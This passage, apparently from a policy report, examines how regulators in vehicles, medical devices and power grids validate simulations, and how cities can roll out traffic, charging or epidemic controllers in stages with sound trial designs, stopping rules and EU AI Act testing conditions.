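The EU regulation sets no threshold, unlike the British traffic guidelines with their GEH limit of 5. This is sensible for a rule that covers everything from tyre models to radar models, but it means that much depends on the manufacturer's argument and the authority's skill. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which compares five frameworks for assessing simulations, calls this one general and qualitative, and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. It adds that all five assess models one at a time, while a toolchain combines many. A sensor model and a braking model could each pass and still produce a wrong result together. The regulation lists a test of the integrated system among its options, but the manufacturer may choose others.

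Good agreement also applies only to the conditions that were compared. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, whose protocol for virtual tests lets the simulated car perceive its surroundings perfectly. A pass therefore supports claims about how the car reacts to a pedestrian it has seen, but not about whether it will see the pedestrian.

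### Audits and yearly reports

Two other requirements make approval depend less on the simulation. The authority audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, its procedures for finding and fixing hazards, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. If the authority finds serious failings that the manufacturer does not fix at once, it must withdraw the certificate, and the vehicle may also lose its approval.

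After the vehicle is on sale, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. It must also report every year on how the system has performed, and show that nothing observed on the road is inconsistent with the safety performance assessed before the sale. This is the closest the regulation comes to testing the stability premise. But the yearly report covers the vehicle's safety record, not the simulator's accuracy. A simulator that underestimated both how often people step into the road and how well the car brakes could still match the overall record if the two errors happened to cancel out.

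In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for cars that park themselves, as a step towards approving them in unlimited numbers. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The amendment left the rules on simulation unchanged.

### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, but it was still not in force in early December. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the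 end of January 2027.

A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, serves countries with other approval systems, including the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of it.

According to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the *safety case* than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main passages on testing. Foretellix sells software for meeting these requirements, so it benefits if they sound demanding, but the quoted wording is clear enough.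 Manufacturers must explain how they chose their scenarios and which metrics and targets they used. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests together give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events".

An amendment to the global text, proposed in June 2026 and listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs reports that guidance the European Commission proposed in April would also allow virtual tests within the toolchain's scope, but a test run in the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat any error in that simulator.

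The regulation needs further work. In October 2026, the British delegation listed requirements in it that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement (documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Negotiators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations, but have yet to agree on levels of credibility or safety margins. Even specialists find it hard to measure how well a simulation agrees with reality. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a facility that connects a real car to simulated traffic, and its developers are still working on a number for how closely the two correspond.

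### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, starts with the decision that the simulation will inform rather than with the model. Its November 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

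Take a company that wants to sell a new size of stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open.

1. The *question of interest* is the decision to be made. Will the new stent survive ten years in the body, or about 400 million heartbeats?
2. The *context of use* defines what the model contributes to the answer. The company might use it to find the size under the greatest stress and then test that size in a laboratory, or it might use the model instead of the laboratory test.
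3. *Model influence* is the weight of the simulation relative to the other evidence. It is moderate if a laboratory test follows and high if none does.
4. *Decision consequence* is the harm that a wrong decision could cause. It is high here, because a broken stent can block the artery.
5. Influence and consequence together make up the *model risk*. The higher the risk, the stricter the company's *credibility goals* should be.

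V&V 40 divides credibility into 13 factors, and the company sets a goal for each. For example, its goal for comparing the model's output with a test result can range from judging by eye that two curves agree to calculating the difference and accounting for the uncertainty in each. Two of the factors concern *applicability*, the relevance of the validation tests to the intended use. A stent model's match with tests on straight tubes may be weak evidence that it is accurate for a curved artery.

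Bodies also adapt. For example, the bone around a stiff hip implant can thin because the implant carries part of the load. But bone responds to the load itself and does not anticipate the surgeon's next decision, so data from earlier implants remain useful. The FDA's guidance covers models built on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. It would therefore not cover virtual players trained to imitate people, like those in the pool game, even if they were part of a medical device.

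### A signal controller under the medical scheme

The FDA's scheme is a useful way to work out how much evidence a controller needs, though nobody has to apply it to traffic. Suppose a city has trained a signal controller in a simulator that matches traffic on mornings not used to calibrate it. The city could let the controller advise an operator or run the signals alone.

| | Advice to an operator | Acting alone |
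| --- | --- | --- |
| Question of interest | Are the suggestions good enough to show to the operator? | Can the city hand over the signals? |
| Context of use | The simulator screens suggestions, and the operator checks each one against the cameras | The simulator supplies the main evidence that the controller is safe and useful |
| Model influence | Moderate | High |
| Decision consequence | Low to moderate: the operator can reject a bad plan | High: a bad plan can block several junctions and delay ambulances |
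| Credibility goals | The simulator ranks signal plans correctly on unseen mornings | It also predicts the effect of an earlier signal change, with its uncertainty, and copes with failed sensors and crashes |

The lower rating for advice applies only if the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree. If the operator accepts every suggestion within seconds at rush hour, the controller is in effect acting alone, and the city should use the right-hand column.

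An operator can cancel a plan that produces a visible queue, but will hardly notice slow adaptation, such as a faster road attracting ten new drivers a week. In the two-road town, 500 newcomers used up all the time saved. At ten a week, that takes 50 weeks, whether a person or a computer approves the signal plans. The city should therefore ask for evidence about newcomers in both cases, even though the table lists it only for the controller that acts alone.

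The applicability factors give a reviewer grounds to insist on this. Accurately predicting traffic on mornings without a signal change is little evidence that the simulator can predict how drivers react to one. If the city has no earlier signal change to test against, V&V 40 lets it collect more evidence, give the model less influence on the decision, or narrow the context of use.

### Power grids

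Planners of the North American grid must keep checking their models against real events. This requirement comes from MOD-033, a mandatory reliability standard for the planners who simulate how each region's grid would cope with future demand and equipment failures. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes such standards, and the energy regulator FERC approves them and can enforce them with fines.

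The version that took effect in 2021 requires planners to make two comparisons at least once every 24 months. In one, they compare the power flows and voltages in their model with those on the real grid at a given time. In the other, they simulate a real disturbance that occurred nearby, such as the sudden loss of a power station, and compare the result with recordings of how the grid responded. If no suitable disturbance occurs within 24 months, they use the next one. Planners must also write down how they decide that a difference is unacceptable and how they will resolve it. Grid operators must supply the recordings within 30 days of a request.

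An outage on 10 August 1996 shows why such comparisons matter. A series of failures on power lines and at power stations set off swings in power across western North America, which grew until the grid split into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost electricity. When Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) put the same failures into the planners' standard model, in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, the simulated swings died away. A planner who had simulated these failures beforehand would have concluded that the grid could survive them.

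The engineers reproduced the outage only after changing several parts of the model, including the controls of a long direct-current line, the response of power stations to falling frequency, and the way customers' equipment draws power. This was calibration to a single event, and other combinations of changes might have fitted it too. The revised model still has to be tested against the next disturbance, which is a good reason to repeat the comparison regularly instead of validating a model once.

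Equipment changes as well as behaviour. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronics that can react to a disturbance in ways older grid models leave out. In 2023, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to strengthen its rules on modelling this equipment.

### Would these rules detect adaptation?

| | EU driverless vehicles | FDA guidance on devices | MOD-033 |
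| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stated use | Conditions in which the vehicle may drive | Context of use | Planning studies of one region's grid |
| Comparison before use | Track and road tests | Laboratory, animal or patient data | Recordings of the existing grid |
| Comparison after deployment | Yearly, for the vehicle's safety | Not required for the model | At least every 24 months, for the model |
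| Who proposes the tolerance | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Planner |
| People's reactions | One optional part of the validation | Outside the main concern | Only as they appear in recorded demand |

All three regimes tie the evidence to a stated use, so claiming that a simulator is "validated" in general would not be enough to justify a controller. Only MOD-033 requires people to compare the model with actual events after it has come into use. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA under separate rules, but those reports need not lead anyone to revisit a simulation.

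The EU regulation comes closest to covering how the public reacts. It distinguishes *open-loop* simulation, which replays recorded traffic, from *closed-loop* simulation, in which other road users respond to the vehicle. It also lists "road user interaction" among the models a manufacturer may validate, but the manufacturer can choose to validate other parts instead, and the interaction lasts only seconds. The rules for simulation don't require manufacturers to assess whether people will behave differently after living with driverless cars for a year.

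Suppose a driverless car fails to stop for one in 100,000 people who step out in front of it, and someone steps out once every 1,000 kilometres. The car then hits someone once every 100 million kilometres. If pedestrians learn that these cars nearly always stop, they may step out five times as often, and the car would then hit someone every 20 million kilometres. It would still pass the same tests, because they measure how the car responds to a pedestrian, not how often it meets one. The yearly report should eventually show the increase. A regulator could also argue that such pedestrians are among the "foreseeable" conditions in the UN text, though the passages that Foretellix quotes do not mention them.

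MOD-033 can detect adaptation only after it has happened. If thousands of electric cars start charging at the same minute, their demand will appear in the next comparison, provided it is large enough to show on the high-voltage grid. The overloads in Alberta's experiment would not appear, because they occurred on transformers that serve about ten homes each. Planners also study the grid as it may be in ten years, and a comparison with today's grid cannot validate their assumptions about how people will use electricity then.

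### No rule for simulated publics

No binding rule appears to set a general standard for the behavioural models that developers use to justify traffic, energy or epidemic controllers. The EU's AI Act regulates how developers may test certain AI systems under real conditions, but it does not specify how to validate a simulated population. The British targets for traffic models are only guidance, and Belfrage's team found no sign that public bodies formally assess the social simulations they use.

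The US Environmental Protection Agency's transportation conformity rule, which governs air quality, comes closest to an exception. In regions with serious smog and more than 200,000 city residents, planners must show that their transport plans fit the limits on pollution, and the rule sets conditions for the travel models they use. Planners must validate these models against traffic counts no more than ten years old. The models must also be "reasonably sensitive" to changes in the time and cost of travel. A model that fixed each road's share of drivers would match the counts but fail the sensitivity requirement, because its drivers would not respond to travel time.

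The rule doesn't specify how strongly a model's drivers should react or require planners to check that reaction against how real drivers reacted to an earlier change, so a model whose drivers react far too weakly might still pass. It also has an exemption relevant to controllers, which lets a city approve and install a project to synchronise its traffic signals without meeting these requirements. Planners must still include the larger projects in later pollution estimates.

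## Rolling out a controller in stages

No binding rule specifies how closely a simulated public must resemble the real one, so much of the evidence about how people adapt has to come from the controller's first months in service. A developer can gather this evidence at modest risk by expanding the controller's powers in steps and writing down before each step what result would justify the next.

| Stage | Premises it tests | What it cannot test | Evidence for the next step |
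| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Fit to past records; exploitation, if a second simulator is available | Stability | The controller beats the present rule under every behavioural rule that fits the data |
| Shadow mode | Fit on live data, including faulty sensors | Stability, and the result of any decision | Several weeks, some of them bad ones, without a dangerous output |
| Advice to an operator | Exploitation that an expert can recognise | Stability when the controller acts alone | Operators reject bad suggestions, and results hold up in periods with advice |
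| Limited control with hard bounds | Stability, for quick reactions | Crowding on a larger scale, slow adaptation | The effect matches a forecast made in advance, and the bounds seldom change a decision |
| Wider control | Stability when many people react at once; margin | Adaptation that takes years | The benefit of treating everyone exceeds the cost, even at the low end of the estimate |
| Full operation | Slow adaptation; margin | What would happen without the controller, unless it is sometimes off | Regular renewal on fresh evidence |

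An operator who reviews each suggestion can stop a plan that would block a junction, but the review may become a formality if the suggestions are nearly always good. The developer can test for this by inserting deliberately bad plans, which the software blocks if the operator accepts them. Even an operator who catches all 20 of 20 test plans could be missing up to 14% of bad plans, at 95% confidence. An advisory stage also provides little evidence of stability, because the public experiences a mixture of the controller's decisions and the operator's.

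Hard bounds are limits that the controller cannot override, such as the 20 to 73 mph range for the cars in the Nashville test. They cap the harm from a single decision, but they also affect what the trial measures. If they alter half of the controller's decisions, good results may be due to the bounds, and loosening them then amounts to deploying an untested controller.

Developers often skip stages. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* reports that the developers on I-24 refined the safety guards until the speed-limit controller behaved well in shadow mode, then put it in control of all 67 signs on the same day. The guards limited what could go wrong, but no signs were left on the old rule for comparison.

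The size of each step matters too. On the neighbourhood cable from the charging example, the company could safely double its pilot from 10 cars to 20 and then to 40. The next doubling, to 80, would put 710 kW on a cable built for 500 kW. The company could foresee this from the load on the cable, which already reaches 430 kW with 40 cars, but not from the drivers' behaviour.

### The limits of shadow mode

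During shadow mode, the old system stays in charge, so people don't experience the controller's decisions and can't react to them. A developer therefore learns nothing more about how people would adapt to the controller by running shadow mode for longer.

Shadow mode also hides the situations the controller's own decisions would create, even if people never adapt. Suppose a charging controller in shadow mode decides at 10 p.m. to delay charging 40 cars until 2 a.m. The cars charge anyway and are full by 2 a.m., so the test never shows how the controller would handle 40 cars that still need charging.

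Shadow mode is still a good test of whatever does not depend on the controller's decisions. A few weeks of it could reveal faults like those on the first day of the Nashville test, such as late commands and missing data from the server. Developers can also count how often live readings fall outside the range the simulator produced, and test forecasts of what happens under the old rule.

### Why a small pilot can mislead

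When a controller acts on some people, it usually affects others too. This is called *interference*, and it can make even a well-run pilot a poor predictor of what happens at full deployment.

Take an app that advises drivers on their route. Without it, everyone takes 25 minutes. When the app advises 10% of drivers, they find a quiet shortcut and take 20 minutes, while the others still take 25. When it advises everyone, the shortcut fills up and everyone takes 24 minutes.

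Let Y₁(p) be the average outcome for treated people when a share p of the population is treated, and Y₀(p) the average for untreated people. The difference between the two groups at share p is

D(p) = Y₁(p) − Y₀(p)

and the total effect of moving from nobody to everybody is

T = Y₁(1) − Y₀(0).

Here D(0.1) is 20 − 25 = −5 minutes, and T is 24 − 25 = −1 minute. The pilot measured the 5-minute difference correctly, and would have done so with any number of randomly chosen drivers. The mistake is to assume that everyone will save 5 minutes. If using the app is as burdensome to each driver as 2 extra minutes of travel, the pilot supports a deployment that leaves everyone worse off.

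Suppose the town also tries advising half of its drivers, who then take 22 minutes.

| Share advised | Advised drivers | Other drivers | Difference | Average for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | | 25 min | | 25 min |
| 10% | 20 min | 25 min | 5 min | 24.5 min |
| 50% | 22 min | 25 min | 3 min | 23.5 min |
| 100% | 24 min | | | 24 min |

The average is lowest when only half of the drivers receive advice. Neither the 10% pilot nor a comparison between advising no drivers and advising all of them would show this. The town would still have to decide whether it is fair to leave half of its drivers without advice.

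Interference can also hide a benefit. If a few controlled cars smooth traffic for everyone behind them, drivers with and without a controller save the same amount of fuel. The difference between the two groups is then zero, even though the total fuel saving may be large.

### Job counselling in 235 French labour markets

A trial is most misleading when a programme helps some people by harming the comparison group. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) looked for this in a French programme that didn't involve AI. Private agencies coached graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months, or for most of the past 18. If the coached graduates simply took jobs that others would have got, the others' losses would make the programme look more successful in an ordinary trial.

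The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the five markets to offer coaching to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers, then randomly chose which jobseekers to offer it to. The markets at 0% show what happens when nobody gets coaching. The table gives the results, in percentage points, after eight months for people who had no job at the start.

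| Comparison | Fixed-term job of at least six months | Any stable job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People offered coaching, against others in the same markets | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People not offered it, against markets without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| People offered coaching, against markets without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 2.5 points in stable jobs. If the estimates are right, more than four fifths of that gain reflects losses among people in the same markets who were not offered coaching. However, the 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the 1.3-point loss and the net gains in the last row are not significant. The losses appeared only among men, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain. Earlier studies of other programmes found mixed evidence of such losses.

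The losses should have grown with the share of people offered coaching, but the study could not detect this. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the offer from 25% to 75% of them raised the share of all young jobseekers offered coaching by only 9.5 points. About a third of those offered coaching took it up. A traffic trial could have the same problem. If a fifth of a town's drivers use an app, advising all of its users tests the effect of advising only 20% of the town's drivers.

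Displacement was strongest in depressed areas during the recession, and the researchers found no significant losses elsewhere. Similarly, a route-advice trial in the quiet weeks of August might find no crowding. The programme's gains also faded over time, so the result depended on when it was measured.

### Designs that measure the total effect

A simpler design gives the controller to whole areas chosen at random and compares them with the rest. People within an area can affect one another without spoiling the comparison, as long as few of them cross into other areas. But each area counts as roughly one observation, however many people live there. Suppose travel times in similar towns typically change by 2 minutes more or less than average over the trial, for reasons unrelated to the controller. With ten towns in each group, the estimate is uncertain by about 1.8 minutes either way, so the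 trial is too small to reliably detect the app's total effect of 1 minute. Having an 80% chance of detecting that effect would take about 63 towns in each group.

Varying the share treated from area to area, as the French study did, can also reveal crowding and the best share to treat. This needs even more areas because it divides them into more groups. The French study had 235 areas and was still too small for part of its purpose.

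A *switchback* needs only one area. The developer turns the controller on and off for everyone, in a random order of mornings or weeks, and compares the periods when it was on with those when it was off. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use this design to test prices. If mornings in one town vary as much as the towns above do, and do not influence one another, 63 mornings with the controller and 63 without would be enough, which is about 25 working weeks.

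But mornings do influence one another, and this *carry-over* makes the "off" periods a poor guide to what would happen without the controller. Stockholm ran something like a very slow switchback when it turned its charge on and off once, on dates that politicians chose. Traffic was 22% below its 2005 level with the charge on, and still 5% to 10% below that level in the year the charge was off. A researcher who compared only the "on" and "off" periods would have found an effect of 12 to 17 percentage points instead of 22, understating it by between a quarter and almost half.

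Developers can reduce carry-over by using longer periods and discarding the data from the start of each. If drivers take two days to settle, weekly switching leaves three usable working days out of five. Longer periods do not help with slow adaptation. People who gradually take up driving because a road has improved will also drive on mornings when the controller is off, so the comparison leaves out much of the delay they cause.

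*Stepped introduction* is better suited to slow changes. If twelve districts receive the controller in random order, one a month, the first has used it for eleven months when the last one starts. The developer can check whether the benefit in the early districts is shrinking. However, fewer districts are without the controller each month, so it becomes harder to separate the controller's effect from that of the season or a change in fuel prices.

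A reversible trial runs for a fixed time and then stops, which shows whether behaviour returns to what it was. But people who know the end date may avoid changes that are hard to undo. They might try the bus for seven months but not move house or sell a car.

These weaknesses differ, so a city could combine designs, for example by switching the controller off in randomly chosen weeks during a stepped introduction.

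### Stopping and falling back

A stopping rule should specify a measurement, a threshold, who has to act and how quickly. Managers should set it before the trial, because they will be tempted to explain away bad results once they have invested in the controller.

Serious accidents are usually too rare to serve as the only alarm. I-24 had about 42 crashes a month before the variable speed limits. Suppose managers had decided to suspend a controller after any month with 53 or more. Chance alone would trigger this rule in about one normal month in twenty, so the odds of at least one false alarm in a year would be nearly even. If the controller raised crashes by 20%, the rule would still take two or three months on average to trigger, and roughly 20 extra crashes would happen in that time. Managers therefore also need a more frequent warning sign, such as hard braking. They can set a sensitive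 threshold if a false alarm does little harm, which depends on what replaces the controller.

If the controller has to be withdrawn, the previous system may work worse than it used to because people have adapted to the new one. In the two-road town, the new signals eventually drew 1,500 drivers to road A. If the town restored the old signals all at once, the trip would take 40 minutes on the first morning, compared with 25 before the project began. A gradual return would give drivers time to change their plans.

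A fallback must also work when many devices need it at once. If 120 chargers lose contact with their controller and all start at full power, they overload the cable. If each one drops to 2 kW instead, the total load is 390 kW and every car still gains 16 kWh over eight hours. Some drivers start the day with less charge than they wanted, but the neighbourhood keeps its electricity.

Monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the people or the equipment, requires a fixed baseline. Ten new drivers a week add six seconds a week to the trip on road A. Nobody would notice that from one week to the next, and an alarm that compares each month with the one before might never go off. After six months the trip is 2.6 minutes longer, a clear difference from the original forecast. The town should also count the drivers to see whether newcomers are causing the delay. After each retraining, the developers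 should return the new policy to shadow mode.

An exit plan covers the possibility that the controller works but the public or a new government no longer wants it. For this, the city needs staff who can still run the old system, a contract that lets it leave the supplier, and a date when the controller's authority expires unless someone renews it.

### Consent and risk

In the French study, coaching was voluntary, but the people who may have lost jobs to coached graduates had no say. Participants' consent does not cover other people affected by interference. A city also cannot get consent from everyone who might drive through a junction, and a trial limited to volunteers would show only how volunteers behave.

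For a shared road or cable, public approval has to partly replace individual consent. The city can publish the plan, the stopping rules and the name of the person responsible, and offer compensation for losses such as an undercharged car. It should also consider which district goes first, because starting with the one least likely to complain would place the risk on people with little influence. A random order shares the risk more fairly and gives better evidence.

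### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates such trials if the AI system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to draft guidelines, classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything. A signal controller could therefore become high-risk when it moves from analysis to control.

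The boundary is less clear for electricity. Software that forecasts demand or warns a control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, but the European Commission does classify software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about distributing load. The Commission's examples do not include managed charging. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A charging company could say that its software only lowers bills, and a regulator could reply that a failure might cut off a neighbourhood's power.

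The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets developers test high-risk systems in the real world before putting them into service. Its main conditions are these:

- The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has to approve it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.
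- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, with an exception for some police uses.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions.
- After a serious incident, the developer reports it and fixes the problem immediately, or else suspends or ends the test. The developer must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.
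- The developer is liable for any damage under existing law.

Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that participants must learn how to request the reversal of a decision.

These rules suit a system that makes decisions about identifiable individuals better than one that controls traffic at a junction. The Act defines a test subject as a person who "participates" in the test. If that includes every passing driver, a city could hardly obtain the consent it needs, but if it doesn't, drivers lose the protection that consent is meant to provide. The controller's effects also can't always be reversed, because changing a red light back to green does not recover the minutes an ambulance lost.

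The time limit can also be too short to reveal slow adaptation. After 26 weeks, the two-road town would have 260 newcomers, and its original commuters would still save 2.4 minutes each. That saving would disappear by week 50, just within the maximum extension. The test would miss effects that take years to appear.

Developers can also use a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised programme in which they agree on a plan with the authorities and test a system for a limited time. This can include real-world testing, but according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), processing personal data in the sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. A charging controller that relied on households' records would therefore in effect be in shadow mode, and the test could not reveal adaptation. A signal controller that used only anonymous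 vehicle counts would avoid this problem.

The 2026 amendments postponed several deadlines and extended real-world testing to more products. The extended testing rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Extended rules on real-world testing |
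| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a sandbox in operation, alone or with others |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for traffic and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

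A city that puts a signal controller into service before 2 December 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design after the 2027 date. A private grid operator in the same position has no final deadline, so its controller could stay exempt from the main duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Cities have time to run a staged trial but face little legal pressure to do so.

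A new Article 60a allows member states to set up their own frameworks for testing AI in products such as vehicles and machinery. It keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but drops the requirement that decisions be reversible, which would be hard to meet with a moving car.

### When there is no time for stages

In an epidemic, waiting for evidence can do more harm than deploying a flawed controller. The Illinois modellers assumed that an unchecked outbreak doubles every 2.5 days. At that rate, infections would grow almost fiftyfold during a two-week pilot. A government that required shadow mode, then advice, then a trial in one region might finish its evaluation after the hospitals had filled up.

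This is a strong argument for acting quickly, but a much weaker one for giving a new controller full power. Officials can impose a simple measure everywhere on the first day, such as a fixed limit on gatherings, and phase in only the controller's authority to change it. The delay then means losing only the extra benefit the controller would add to the simple measure, since the epidemic is not left unchecked in the meantime.

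Some stages can also take place before the emergency. Health agencies can connect the data feeds, train the operators and test the fallback in a quiet year. They can rehearse during an ordinary flu season, though people fear flu less than a new virus and will react differently. Some stages can be very short if results arrive quickly. Eva got its results within days, but a lockdown controller would have to wait weeks to see its effect on deaths.

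The reply fails if no simple measure is good enough. Officials may then have to use the controller everywhere at once, based on a simulation. They can still randomly assign regions to slightly stricter or looser versions of its rule from the start. This delays nobody and lets officials compare the versions as soon as the first results arrive, although travel between regions will make the comparison less clear.
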